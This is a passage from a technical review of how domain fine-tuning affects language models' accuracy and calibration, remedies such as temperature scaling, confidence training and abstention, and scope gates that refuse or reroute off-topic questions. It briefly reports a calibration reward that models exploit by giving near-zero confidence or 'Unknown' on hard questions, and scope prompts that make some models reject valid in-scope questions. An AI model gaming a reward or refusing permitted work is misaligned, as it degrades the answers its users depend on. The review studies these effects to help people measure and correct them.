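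- policy questions, with 1,857 training examples, whose answers follow from a stated rule, such as whether a proposed action is eligible;
- market questions, with 15,640 training examples, about how the shares of 40 large US companies would move over the next 1 to 21 trading days.

On the general benchmark, the policy copies scored 9 to 23 points lower than the general copies, and the market copies scored 15 to 45 points lower. The gaps were mostly smaller in larger models. For the market copies, the gap was 45.3 points at 0.8 billion parameters and 14.5 points at 27 billion.

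These figures compare each finance copy with a copy trained on the general benchmark, not with the base model, and Kumar didn't report how the base models scored on that benchmark. Part of the gap therefore comes from what the general copy gained by training on it. Kumar also tested the copies on an outside panel of 764 decision questions that none of them had trained on, which helps to separate that gain from any loss caused by the finance training. The table gives the results for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaged over three training runs except where marked.

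| Training | General benchmark | Outside panel | Policy questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General only | 81.2% | 64.9% (one run) | 75.1% |
| Policy only | 62.7% | 61.9% | 99.2% |
| Market only | 46.1% | 46.1% | not reported |
| All three mixed | 81.3% | 62.5% | 99.7% |

The policy copy was 18.5 points behind the general copy on the benchmark but only 3 points behind on the outside panel. Most of the benchmark gap probably came from the general copy's training on similar questions. The market copy was 35 points behind on the benchmark and 19 points behind on the panel, which looks more like real damage. Market training used about eight times as many examples as policy training, and its labels were much noisier, so Kumar couldn't tell which of these differences mattered.

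### Mixing general and financial data

To remedy this, Kumar combined all three sets (32,073 examples) and trained one copy on the mixture. At 2 billion parameters, the mixed copy matched the general copy on the benchmark and the policy copy on policy questions. In a single run at 3.7 billion parameters, it scored 100% on policy questions and 83.4% on the benchmark, compared with 82.5% on the benchmark for the general copy.

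The drawbacks were small. In single runs, accuracy on the outside panel was 0.9 points lower than the general copy's at the smaller size and 1.1 points lower at the larger. Expected calibration error (ECE) on market questions was higher than the market copy's, at 0.044 versus 0.026 for the smaller size and 0.041 versus 0.030 for the larger.

The recovery on the benchmark is less impressive because the mixture included the benchmark's own training questions. Mixing clearly let one model learn all three tasks, and it avoided the market copy's poor results on unfamiliar questions. But there is little sign that it made the model better at those questions than policy training alone, since the mixed copy's average on the outside panel was less than a point above the policy copy's. A bank that tries this remedy should test the model on questions unlike any in the mixture.

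### Where training helps and where the base model sets the limit

Financial training doesn't have to reduce general ability. In *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation*, Ashkboos, Desai and Ghita (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to sort financial headlines into 35 types of event. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. In the five best settings, accuracy rose from 77.3% to between 80.0% and 80.7%, while scores for general knowledge, science and following instructions stayed about the same or rose slightly.

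The researchers chose those settings from a search of 432 training runs because the resulting models beat the base model on every task, so the results show what careful tuning can achieve rather than what a typical developer will get. LoRA alone doesn't guarantee the result, since Kumar also used it and Li and Liu used a variant of it.

The choice of base model can matter more than the financial training. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find 4,123 errors planted in 973 Chinese financial documents. It scored the models by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged sentences that were wrong. The general model Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.9 out of 100. Two finance models built on it, DianJin-R1 and Fin-R1, scored 15.8 and 3.2. Qwen3-14B, a newer and larger general model, scored 43.2.

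Training Qwen3-14B on error detection raised its score to 53.9 and changed its results on five other kinds of financial task by no more than about two points. Training a strong base model for the exact task worked much better here than using a finance model trained for something else.

Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1 ranked in the opposite order in *FinChain* (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025), which used templates to generate calculation problems on 58 financial topics. Fin-R1 got 52.8% of the final answers right and DianJin-R1 got 37.7%. Both did worse than the model they came from, Qwen2.5-7B, which got 65.4%. The abstract's claim that adapting models to finance can substantially narrow the gap in financial reasoning fits another finance model, Fin-o1, better. It scored 52.8%, while the two general models of its size scored about 32% and 33%.

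*BizCompass* (2026) reports that financial fine-tuning helped substantially on simple knowledge questions but only marginally on questions about tables and on general financial questions.

Small base models often misread tables before any specialised training. *FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) hid numbers in sentences from large US companies' annual reports and asked general models to recover them from the tables and surrounding text. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 95.6%, Llama-3.1-8B 47.5% and Qwen-3-8B 30.6%. A common mistake was to get the digits right and the scale wrong, such as "$150" for $150 million. Correcting only the scale would have raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on the values from 37.0% to 57.7%. If a finance model built on one of these models makes the same mistake, its specialised training may not be the cause.

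### Insurance, tax and personal advice

An employee at a bank with a model for analysing company accounts might ask it whether an insurance policy covers a flooded branch, how the tax office treats a share award, or whether to move a pension. These questions are adjacent to the model's specialty, and there seems to be no published test comparing a finance model with its base model on tax or personal advice.

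In the study by He and colleagues, DianJin-R1 beat its base model on stock research reports, with an F1 of 19.9 against 13.2, but scored lower on insurance contracts, with 3.5 against 5.0. It also led on legal documents (6.0 against 3.1) and tender announcements (17.5 against 9.4). Its lead was larger on tender announcements than on stock research reports, so it didn't shrink steadily as documents became less like research reports. Both models found so few errors in insurance contracts and legal documents that there was little room for a difference. Many of those documents were also much longer, which lowered scores for every model.

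Li and Liu's method could fill part of this gap. A tester could take 200 excerpts from company reports and 200 from insurance policies or tax guidance, remove the amounts from half of each set, and have the specialist and its base model summarise all 400. The tester could then calculate a difference in differences for fabrication. The flagged amounts should be checked by hand, because Li and Liu's detector wrongly flagged amounts that the base model had copied from real filings.

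### Calibration on financial questions

Specialised training improved calibration within finance in two of these studies. In the five settings chosen by Ashkboos and colleagues, the Brier score on headlines fell from 0.860 to between 0.234 and 0.324. Some of this improvement probably came from learning how the labels are written. The base model chose the right label 77.3% of the time when it wrote out its answer, but only 52.6% when the researchers ranked the labels by probability. Training on a larger model's written reasoning as well as the labels gave worse Brier scores than training on the labels alone. Ashkboos and colleagues measured calibration only on headlines, so the effect on other financial questions is unknown.

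On Kumar's market questions, the untrained models had an ECE of 0.14 to 0.36. Market training reduced it to between 0.026 and 0.044, but a simple table of past frequencies had an even lower ECE, 0.019. The trained models were right only 37.0% to 38.3% of the time, about as often as always giving the most frequent past answer (37.9%). They had mostly learned how often shares rise. On yes-or-no questions, 99.9% of the 2-billion-parameter market-trained model's probabilities were between 0.40 and 0.60. Such probabilities are well calibrated but nearly useless for deciding which forecasts to trust.

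Kumar measured how training on general questions affects calibration outside the training material. Kumar trained each general copy on the general benchmark for two passes. In eight of the nine models, the second pass raised ECE on the outside panel. In the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model it rose from 0.060 to 0.086, although accuracy on the panel improved. In the largest K2-Horizon model it rose from 0.037 to 0.066. Longer training on one set of questions can therefore make confidence less reliable on others, and a developer who looks only at accuracy may not notice. Whether training on financial questions would have the same effect is untested.

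General research products can be badly calibrated on financial work too. In *ICBCBench* (2026), a test of financial research tasks, most systems were poorly calibrated, and several products that search and write long reports had calibration errors above 80%. Calibration error doesn't measure whether a system is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, so these results don't establish the paper's conclusion that the products' confidence is essentially unrelated to whether they are right.

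### When the market changes

A financial model's calibration can get worse even if the model and the type of question stay the same. Kumar trained the market copies on data up to 2023 and tested them on questions from 2025. Shares were higher after 21 trading days in 55.5% of cases in the training data and 48.2% in the 2025 data, so a model that had learned the old frequency perfectly would have overestimated the chance of a rise by about 7 percentage points.

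The 9-billion-parameter model was much further off, with an average probability of 67.0% for a rise over 21 days. Kumar suggests that larger models follow the training frequencies more sharply and so make larger errors when those frequencies change. But this model's average was also well above the frequency in its training data, so drift accounts for only about 7 points of its 19-point error and something else must have contributed.

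The evidence that smaller models cope better is also weak. The 2-billion-parameter model had the lowest ECE, 0.026, while the models with 9 billion parameters or more had 0.043 or 0.044. When Kumar repeated that model's training three times, its ECE averaged 0.034, which almost halves the difference. Many of the test questions also covered overlapping periods and shares that move together, so they provide less information than 2,000 independent questions would.

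When Kumar updated the table of past frequencies using a single recent year, the new table did worse on every 2025 measure than the one built from 2016 to 2023, because one year contains too much noise. A tester should take in-domain and adjacent questions from the same period. If the in-domain questions date from 2023 and the adjacent ones from 2025, a change in the market could be mistaken for a failure outside the model's specialty.

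## Restoring calibration by training and recalibration

If a specialist model is overconfident on questions just outside its specialty, a tester can change its prompt, rescale its probabilities or retrain it, depending on how much access the vendor allows. All three can help, but they usually help most on questions similar to those used to make the change.

### Changing only the prompt

Customers of a closed product can usually change only what they type. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that none of the prompts it tested consistently improved calibration in models that answer questions about medical images. Repeated sampling gave better-calibrated confidence than asking the model for a percentage, but took more computation.

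*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found a small benefit from prompting a model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence. The model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.46 on six sets of questions unlike its training material. The prompt lowered this to 0.39, which is still very poor.

### Rescaling the probabilities

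If the vendor exposes the model's probabilities, a tester can adjust them by temperature scaling. The method divides the raw score, or logit, $z_i$ of each possible answer by a temperature *T* before converting the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it. The tester takes questions with known answers and picks the temperature that minimises the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigns to the right answer. The options keep the same ranking by probability, so accuracy doesn't change.

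Suppose a cardiology model answers yes-or-no questions, and its preferred answer always scores 3 points more than the other, which gives a confidence of 95%. If it is right on 82% of cardiology questions, dividing the scores by a temperature of 2 halves the margin and lowers its confidence to the correct 82%. On pregnancy questions the margin is also 3, but the model is right only 65% of the time, so the same temperature leaves it overconfident by 17 percentage points. Correcting its confidence on pregnancy questions alone would take a temperature of almost 5. A single temperature fitted to equal numbers of both kinds of question would give a confidence of about 73%, which is too low for cardiology and too high for pregnancy.

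*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in four general models on multiple-choice questions, some of them medical. It fitted the temperature either on similar questions or on a general question-answering dataset. The table gives the ECE.

| Model | No scaling | Temperature from similar questions | Temperature from general dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
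| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 |

Two of the models were worse calibrated with the temperature from the general dataset than with no scaling. The change between datasets was larger than a move from cardiology to obstetrics, so a hospital might see a smaller effect. More elaborate calibrators can fail in the same way. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a calibrator built on token probabilities did well on familiar data but worse than the raw probabilities on different mathematics questions.

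### Learning which answers to show

Rescaling a model's confidence changes how high it is but does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared rescaling with training a separate selector. Qwen3-14B answered general knowledge questions from TriviaQA and was then asked whether each answer was true, with the probability it gave to "True" used as its confidence. Rescaling improved the Brier score from 0.314 to 0.189 but left AUC at 0.779. The selector, a copy of the model with added weights trained on 8,000 answers marked right or wrong, reached an AUC of 0.852.

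The researchers showed an answer only if its confidence was above a threshold, and otherwise replaced it with "I don't know". They averaged results over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. The recalibrated model showed 20.2% of answers, of which 23.0% were wrong. The selector showed 30.9%, of which 14.5% were wrong. With only a prompt stating the threshold, the model answered 79.4% of questions and got 42.9% of those wrong. Compared with the prompt alone, the selector avoided about 30 wrong answers per 100 questions but also withheld about 19 right ones.

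Terven and colleagues scored abstentions as zero and penalised wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues do. They set the penalty so that a system outscores one that always abstains only if the proportion of correct answers among those it shows exceeds the threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, the selector passed this test on TriviaQA, where 88.7% of the answers it showed were right.

They then used the selector, still calibrated on TriviaQA, on NQ-Open, another set of general knowledge questions. At the same threshold, only 66.2% of the answers it showed were right. Its average score over both thresholds was better than the recalibrated model's but worse than that of a system that never answers. Automatic marking overstated the errors because it rejected some valid answers that differed from the key. Correcting the marks in a reviewed sample brought the selector's average score close to zero but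 not clearly above it.

### Training a model to state its confidence

A developer who can retrain a model can teach it to report its confidence more accurately. Steyvers and colleagues did this with GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, training each model on its own answers. They asked each question ten times, then recorded the most common answer and the share of answers, *s*, that agreed with it.

Agreement alone is a poor target because a model can repeat the same mistake. The researchers therefore looked up how often answers with each level of agreement were right. On MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level questions, an agreement of 0.8 might correspond to an accuracy of only 0.35. The confidence they trained the model to state was

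$$\hat c=a(s)+\varepsilon$$

where *a*(*s*) is the observed accuracy at agreement *s*, and *ε* is random noise between −0.05 and 0.05. The noise led the model to use a wider range of numbers but had little effect on calibration. The training sets contained 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, 2,000 from the school mathematics set GSM8K and 800 from TriviaQA.

The table shows results for GPT-4.1-mini. For each of the first three tests, the model trained on other questions from the same set. For the last three, it trained on those three sets combined and had seen no questions from the test's own subject collection.

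| Test | ECE before → after | AUC before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.61 → 0.05 | 0.52 → 0.68 |
| GSM8K | 0.75 → 0.04 | 0.53 → 0.76 |
| TriviaQA | 0.41 → 0.08 | 0.75 → 0.83 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.71 → 0.75 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.63 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.67 → 0.73 |

The starting errors in the first three rows are very high partly because the researchers removed many questions on which all ten samples agreed, which left a harder set. A hospital shouldn't expect its model's ECE to fall by 0.7. The gains in medicine and law were much smaller, and an ECE of about 0.2 is still too high for a doctor or lawyer to rely on the stated percentages.

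Steyvers and colleagues also trained the models to report confidence by saying which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. This didn't improve GPT-4.1-mini's stated percentages. Its ECE rose from 0.23 to 0.27 in medicine and fell from 0.33 to 0.27 in law, with no overall change across the three unseen tests. Training on percentages didn't make it better at comparing questions either. Training on the two tasks together lowered its ECE to 0.15 in both medicine and law. In Llama, joint training also improved the percentages, but it made comparisons worse than training on comparisons alone. Developers should therefore train and test the form of confidence that users will see.

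Neither model learned any medicine or law in this experiment, so the medical and legal results show how far confidence training carries over to new subjects, but not whether it can repair a model that professional training has made overconfident. A developer who wanted to attempt that repair would need to collect the ten samples after the professional training, because that training may change both the model's answers and how often they agree.

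Much of the improvement came from the accuracy lookup. When the researchers trained GPT-4.1-mini to report raw agreement instead, its ECE on the first three tests was between 0.23 and 0.37. A bank that can't retrain its model could apply the same lookup to repeated samples if it has marked answers to similar questions.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning has a model try out answers and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. Because rewarding only right answers encourages guessing, Damani and colleagues subtracted a penalty for inaccurate confidence:

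$$R=y-(q-y)^2$$

Here *q* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the penalty is the answer's Brier score. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the model earns most by stating *p*, and its average reward is then

$$p-p(1-p)^2-(1-p)p^2=p^2$$

This increases with *p*, so the model also earns most by giving the answer that is most likely to be right.

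The researchers used the reward to train Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. On HotpotQA, ECE was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for ordinary training, and accuracy was about the same (62.1% and 63.0%). On six other sets of questions, ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for ordinary training and 0.40 for the original model. The reward improved calibration on unfamiliar material, but a tester who measured calibration only on HotpotQA would have greatly overestimated how well the reward worked elsewhere.

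If the developer doubles the penalty, the average reward becomes *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative when *p* is below 0.5. On hard questions the model then earns more by giving near-zero confidence to either "Unknown" or an answer it expects to be wrong. Tan, Lin and colleagues observed this in Qwen2.5-3B (*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, 2026). On a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing, the double penalty lowered accuracy from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones, compared with rewarding correctness alone. The single penalty caused almost no loss of accuracy.

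Models trained only to be calibrated, with no reward for correct answers, answered almost no questions correctly. Such a model can have a very low ECE because it is always wrong and gives its answers zero confidence. Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that push a model towards overconfidence or underconfidence while still encouraging correct answers, so a developer can choose which error to risk.

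There is some evidence that these rewards work in medicine. In *CARE*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) used one to train a model that answers questions about medical images. On three benchmarks, the model had higher accuracy and lower ECE than the other methods they compared. All three benchmarks were medical, so the result doesn't show how the model behaves outside medicine.

### Training a model to abstain

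A developer can also reward the reply "I don't know", as Kang and colleagues did in their experiments on unfamiliar questions. Terven and colleagues tried four versions of this approach alongside their selector. The changes they compared did not reliably improve the model's decisions, and results varied between training runs. The runs took almost 24 hours in total, compared with under 2 hours for the selector.

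Such a model's caution may also be hard to adjust. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports that recent studies have found these models tend to answer a similar share of questions whatever incentive the developer sets. A selector avoids this problem because the hospital can move its threshold.

Some models, including the one in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), give the same reply to a question that nobody could answer as to one that is too hard for them. The difference matters to a doctor, who can supply a missing fact in the first case but needs another source in the second. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter model to explain what is missing when it abstains. On the researchers' own test, the model handled unanswerable questions better overall than every other model they tried, some of them much larger.

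Abstention learned on one subject doesn't transfer well to others. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trained models to abstain on questions about when things happened. The models also abstained correctly more often on some other kinds of question, but the paper concludes that the ability is difficult to generalise. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier research that reached the same conclusion, and other work in which fine-tuning weakened a model's ability to abstain. Developers should therefore retest abstention after training a model for a profession, even if the base model abstained well.

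### Preventing overconfidence during professional training

Developers who control the professional training can try to prevent the damage. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that training a model on facts it already knows makes it overconfident. In one experiment, Llama3-8B's accuracy stopped rising after about 200 training steps, but its confidence kept rising. Training it on unfamiliar facts raised accuracy and confidence together.

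The experiments by Gekhman and colleagues and by Kaplan and colleagues, in which unfamiliar facts did the harm, measured whether the model lost facts it had known before. Wang and colleagues measured whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy, so their findings need not conflict with the earlier ones. *Stick to What You Know* studies one remedy, limiting fine-tuning to what the base model knows. That could protect old facts and still make the model overconfident, so a developer who uses it needs to measure both fact retention and calibration.

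Wang and colleagues found that deleting familiar examples didn't consistently improve calibration. Instead, they kept the examples and penalized high confidence on them. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this reduced Llama3-8B's ECE by an average of 57% across seven tasks without lowering its performance. They report that calibration also improved on tests outside the training material.

Somers and Kim (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models for Uncertainty Quantification*, tried a simpler approach called conditional-update fine-tuning, which changes the weights only when the model doesn't know an answer well enough. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on multiple-choice questions. Ordinary fine-tuning made it more overconfident than the base model, while conditional updates made it more underconfident. Underconfidence is usually the safer error, but it leads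 to unnecessary checks of right answers. The confidence scores were more evenly spread, which should make later recalibration easier. Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, found that changing individual facts in a model without retraining it can also cause underconfidence.

Another approach penalises the model for drifting from an earlier version of itself. Kaplan and colleagues trained a model for one pass on facts it already knew and saved a copy. They then trained it on new facts with the loss

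$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{drift}}$$

where the drift term measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from the copy's, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Accuracy on old facts fell by only about 2 points from its peak, compared with 15 in ordinary training, and the model learned almost as many new facts. Limiting changes to the weights themselves, with LoRA or similar methods, worked much less well. On more realistic instruction data, the loss was 1.7 points with the drift penalty and 7.4 without it.

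Kaplan and colleagues didn't measure calibration, and a drift penalty could also preserve any overconfidence in the earlier version. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) measured calibration for a method that adjusts the size of each training step according to the model's current error. In one setting, ordinary fine-tuning worsened the Brier score on TruthfulQA by 14.7 points, and the adaptive method worsened it by 9.1, which is still a considerable loss of calibration.

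Training a model to spread its probabilities more evenly can reduce its accuracy. Jin and colleagues' method reduced Mistral-7B's ECE on unfamiliar multiple-choice questions from 0.335 to 0.082, but accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. Vicuna-7B became better calibrated without losing accuracy, so the same settings may not suit every model.

### Choosing a remedy and testing it

The choice of repair depends on which measurements were poor, because a model whose confidence is uniformly too high needs a different fix from one that can no longer answer questions its base model could answer.

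| Failure found in testing | Remedy to try first | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence too high by a similar amount everywhere, with good AUC | Temperature scaling, fitted on in-domain and adjacent questions | Lower ECE on new questions of both kinds |
| Confidence too high mainly on adjacent questions | Confidence training or a calibration reward that includes adjacent questions | Lower ECE on adjacent topics left out of the training, with no loss of accuracy |
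| Confidence doesn't separate right from wrong answers | A trained selector, or agreement between repeated samples | Higher AUC, and fewer errors when showing the same number of answers |
| The specialist gets questions wrong that its base model got right | A drift penalty, or general questions mixed into the training | Higher accuracy on those questions, followed by a new calibration test |
| The model invents answers to unanswerable questions | Abstention training | More abstention on unanswerable questions, but not on matched answerable ones |
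| The model is underconfident or abstains too often | A temperature below 1, a lower threshold or a weaker penalty | More right answers shown, with an acceptable number of extra errors |

If a drift penalty is too expensive and the specialist doesn't need new facts, the developer can train only the attention layers. In the realistic test by Kaplan and colleagues, this limited the loss on old facts to 0.9 points but improved the model's replies less than ordinary training did.

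After a repair, the tester should check expected calibration error on adjacent questions before looking at the difference in differences, which can rise simply because the repair helped more on in-domain questions. If the repair takes little compute, as temperature scaling does, the tester should also apply it to the base model, because the repaired specialist may still be the worse choice.

The final test should also include whole topics that the developer did not use in the repair. If a developer repairs a cardiology model with questions about pregnancy, new pregnancy questions will show whether the repair worked on that topic. Questions about another topic, such as kidney disease, are needed to show whether it will also help with adjacent topics that nobody thought to include.

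## Refusing or rerouting questions outside the scope

If a hospital can't make a specialist model reliable on every adjacent question, it can check each question before the model answers. A scope gate decides whether a question is within the declared scope. A router sends the question to the specialist model, a general model or a person, or refuses it. Neither changes the specialist model's weights, unlike abstention training, which teaches the model itself to decline.

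A gate for the cardiology assistant should easily reject a question about a tenancy dispute. The question about lisinopril in pregnancy is harder to reject because it is much like the questions the assistant is meant to answer.

### Scope instructions in the prompt

The easiest way to screen out questions outside an assistant's scope is to add a paragraph to its system prompt. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) wrote such prompts for 21 assistants, including one for a bank and one for medical appointments. Each prompt gave the assistant's role, what it may and may not do, a standard reply to outside requests, and examples of good answers and refusals. They took 3,351 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general examination benchmark, to use as the outside questions.

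| Model | In-scope questions accepted | Outside questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.7% | 94.2% |

The leading models of 2025 nearly always followed the instruction, but the smaller and older Claude 3.5 Haiku answered most of the outside questions. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) found the same weakness in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the size of many published specialist models. With only a system prompt, the models rejected an average of 42% of unfamiliar outside requests in one group of tasks and 28% in another. A training method called circuit breakers raised these figures to 79% and 96% without causing the models to reject more in-scope requests. It changes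 the model's internal response to outside requests so much that the model can no longer produce a normal answer.

The results from Lei and colleagues probably overstate how well a gate handles questions near the boundary of its scope. Most MMLU questions have little to do with booking an appointment. ChatGPT wrote the in-scope questions, and the researchers replaced any that their three annotators did not unanimously judge to be in scope. This removed the valid questions nearest the boundary, which a gate is most likely to refuse by mistake.

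Firmer wording can help a model refuse outside questions, but it can also make the model reject valid ones. The researchers added a reminder after each question, telling the model to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt. Llama 3.3 70B then refused 98.4% of outside questions and still accepted 98.3% of valid ones. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the reminder raised the share of outside questions refused from 98.9% to 100%, but cut the share of valid questions accepted from 96.7% to 56.6%. Developers who change a scope instruction should retest it on valid questions too.

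Answering one out-of-scope question can also make a model less likely to refuse later ones. After a human resources assistant built on Llama 3.3 70B answered a disguised out-of-scope question, its refusal rate on undisguised ones fell from 99.6% to 53.0%. The refusal rates of Gemma 3 27B and Mistral 24B barely changed. The test set should therefore include conversations in which the assistant has already answered an out-of-scope question.

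### Text classifiers and GQR-Bench

A separate text classifier can screen questions before they reach the language model. The developer trains it on in-scope questions, and it estimates the probability that a new question is in scope. The system rejects any question whose probability is below a threshold. A higher threshold rejects more out-of-scope questions but also more valid ones. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) measures these errors with precision, the share of rejected questions that were out of scope, and recall, the share of out-of-scope questions that were rejected.

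Šléher, Brach and colleagues (2025), in *Guarded Query Routing for Large Language Models*, built GQR-Bench to compare such classifiers with language models doing the same job. The router must send each question to law, finance or health, or reject it. The test has 9,000 questions from the three professions and 13,457 outside items from seven other datasets, none of which the classifiers saw in training. The score is the harmonic mean

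$$H=\frac{2AB}{A+B}$$

where *A* is the share of valid questions that reach the right profession and *B* is the share of outside items that the router rejects, averaged over the seven datasets. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a router that rejects everything scores zero.

| Router | Valid questions routed correctly | Outside items rejected | Score | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
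| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.7% | 88.0% | 91.7 | 63 ms |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.7% | 87.9% | 91.6 | 667 ms |
| WideMLP | 84.5% | 91.3% | 87.7 | 3.6 ms |
| fastText | 95.8% | 68.9% | 80.1 | 0.09 ms |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.4% | 99.8% | 41.7 | 47 ms |
| BERT | 99.9% | 19.8% | 33.1 | 3.5 ms |

The abstract reports 91% accuracy for language models and 88% for WideMLP in under 4 milliseconds, but both percentages are harmonic-mean scores. WideMLP failed to route 15.5% of valid questions correctly.

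WideMLP is a small neural network that classifies a question by the words it contains, ignoring their order and giving rare words more weight. It computes a separate probability for each of the three professions and rejects the question if all three are below 0.99. Many classifiers instead force the probabilities to add up to one, so a question that belongs to no profession can still get a high probability for one of them. Separate probabilities aren't enough by themselves, since BERT, an older and larger text model, also used them and accepted four fifths of the out-of-scope items.

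Speed matters most to a company that handles millions of questions, since a doctor who waits several seconds for an answer won't notice another 63 milliseconds.

The best threshold depends on the mix of valid and outside questions. Raising WideMLP's threshold from 0.75 to 0.99 improved its score from 82.3 to 87.7. But if the benchmark's rates held at a hospital that received 800 valid questions and 200 outside ones, the higher threshold would catch about 36 more outside questions and mishandle about 73 more valid ones. The hospital might well prefer the 0.75 threshold despite its lower score.

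GQR-Bench provides little evidence about how routers handle adjacent questions. About 84% of its out-of-scope items come from collections of toxic, offensive or hateful text, 15% are general trivia questions, and 1% are about machine learning. The Danish and Slovak items come from collections of hateful or offensive text, so they don't test whether a router would reject an ordinary question in an unsupported language. The benchmark would also count a question about lisinopril in pregnancy as a health question.

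The 128 machine learning questions are the closest to serious questions from another profession. The two best language models rejected fewer than half of them, while WideMLP rejected 94%. Llama Guard, a family of models that screen text for unsafe content, rejected none, so a safety filter cannot replace a scope gate.

Newer models do better on the benchmark. *Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing* (Šléher, Brach and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 open models. Gemma 3 27B had the best score, 96.0, and rejected 99% of the machine learning questions. Qwen3.5 9B reached 95.7 with worked examples in its prompt.

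Some of the smaller models rejected nearly everything. Granite 4 Tiny rejected 99.8% of out-of-scope items but routed only 37.3% of valid questions correctly. The researchers attribute this to its failure to follow the required answer format rather than a lack of knowledge. With worked examples in the prompt, it routed 94.9% of valid questions correctly, but its rejection of out-of-scope items fell to 67.2%. Qwen3.5 2B rejected 77% of the machine learning questions without examples and fewer than 2% with them. The examples also made prompts longer, which increased the delay from 20–50 milliseconds to as much as 280.

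### Gates that read the model's activations

As a language model reads a question, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called activations. These can carry information about the topic before the model starts to answer. An activation gate uses them to score the question, so it requires access to the model's internals.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, build such a gate in four steps:

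1. Run in-scope questions and some sample outside questions through the unchanged model, and record the activations at the last token in every layer.
2. For each layer, fit a formula that turns the activations into a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for outside questions.
3. Choose the layer whose score best separates in-scope from outside questions on fresh examples, as measured by AUC.
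4. Set the rejection threshold using a further set of in-scope questions.

The formula in step 2 is a logistic readout,

$$S(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot z(x)+b)}}$$

where *z*(*x*) is the list of activations for question *x*, and the fitting procedure chooses the weights *w* and the constant *b*. In a timing test, the gate added 1.5% to the 9.6 milliseconds the model needed to read its input.

The second step needs sample outside questions, and those may not resemble the ones users ask. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, train a gate on in-scope text alone. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into a large set of features, with only a few active at once. Many features have a recognisable meaning, such as company acquisitions. The gate keeps the ten strongest features in each layer and learns which features usually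 follow them in the next layer. It gives text with an unusual sequence of features a high score and treats it as outside the scope.

With newsgroup posts as the scope and four unrelated collections as outside text, this gate had an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99. A simpler method did even better, with an AUC above 0.99. It compares the probability of the text under a model fine-tuned on in-scope material with its probability under the original model:

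$$r(x)=\log p_{\text{tuned}}(x)-\log p_{\text{original}}(x)$$

A low value suggests the text is outside the specialist's scope. A hospital that has both a specialist and its base model could try this without training anything, though it would have to run both models on every question.

The autoencoder gate did better than the simpler method when the scope was one category of news and the outside texts came from the other three. On the smaller of two Gemma 2 models, its AUC was between 0.88 and 0.98, compared with 0.73 to 0.82 for the simpler method. The gate did badly on CLINC150, a collection with 150 narrow kinds of user request and a set of requests that fit none of them, with an AUC of 0.74 on the smaller model and 0.84 on the larger. To catch 95% of the outside requests, the gate would have had to turn away 83% of valid requests on the smaller model and 48% on the larger.

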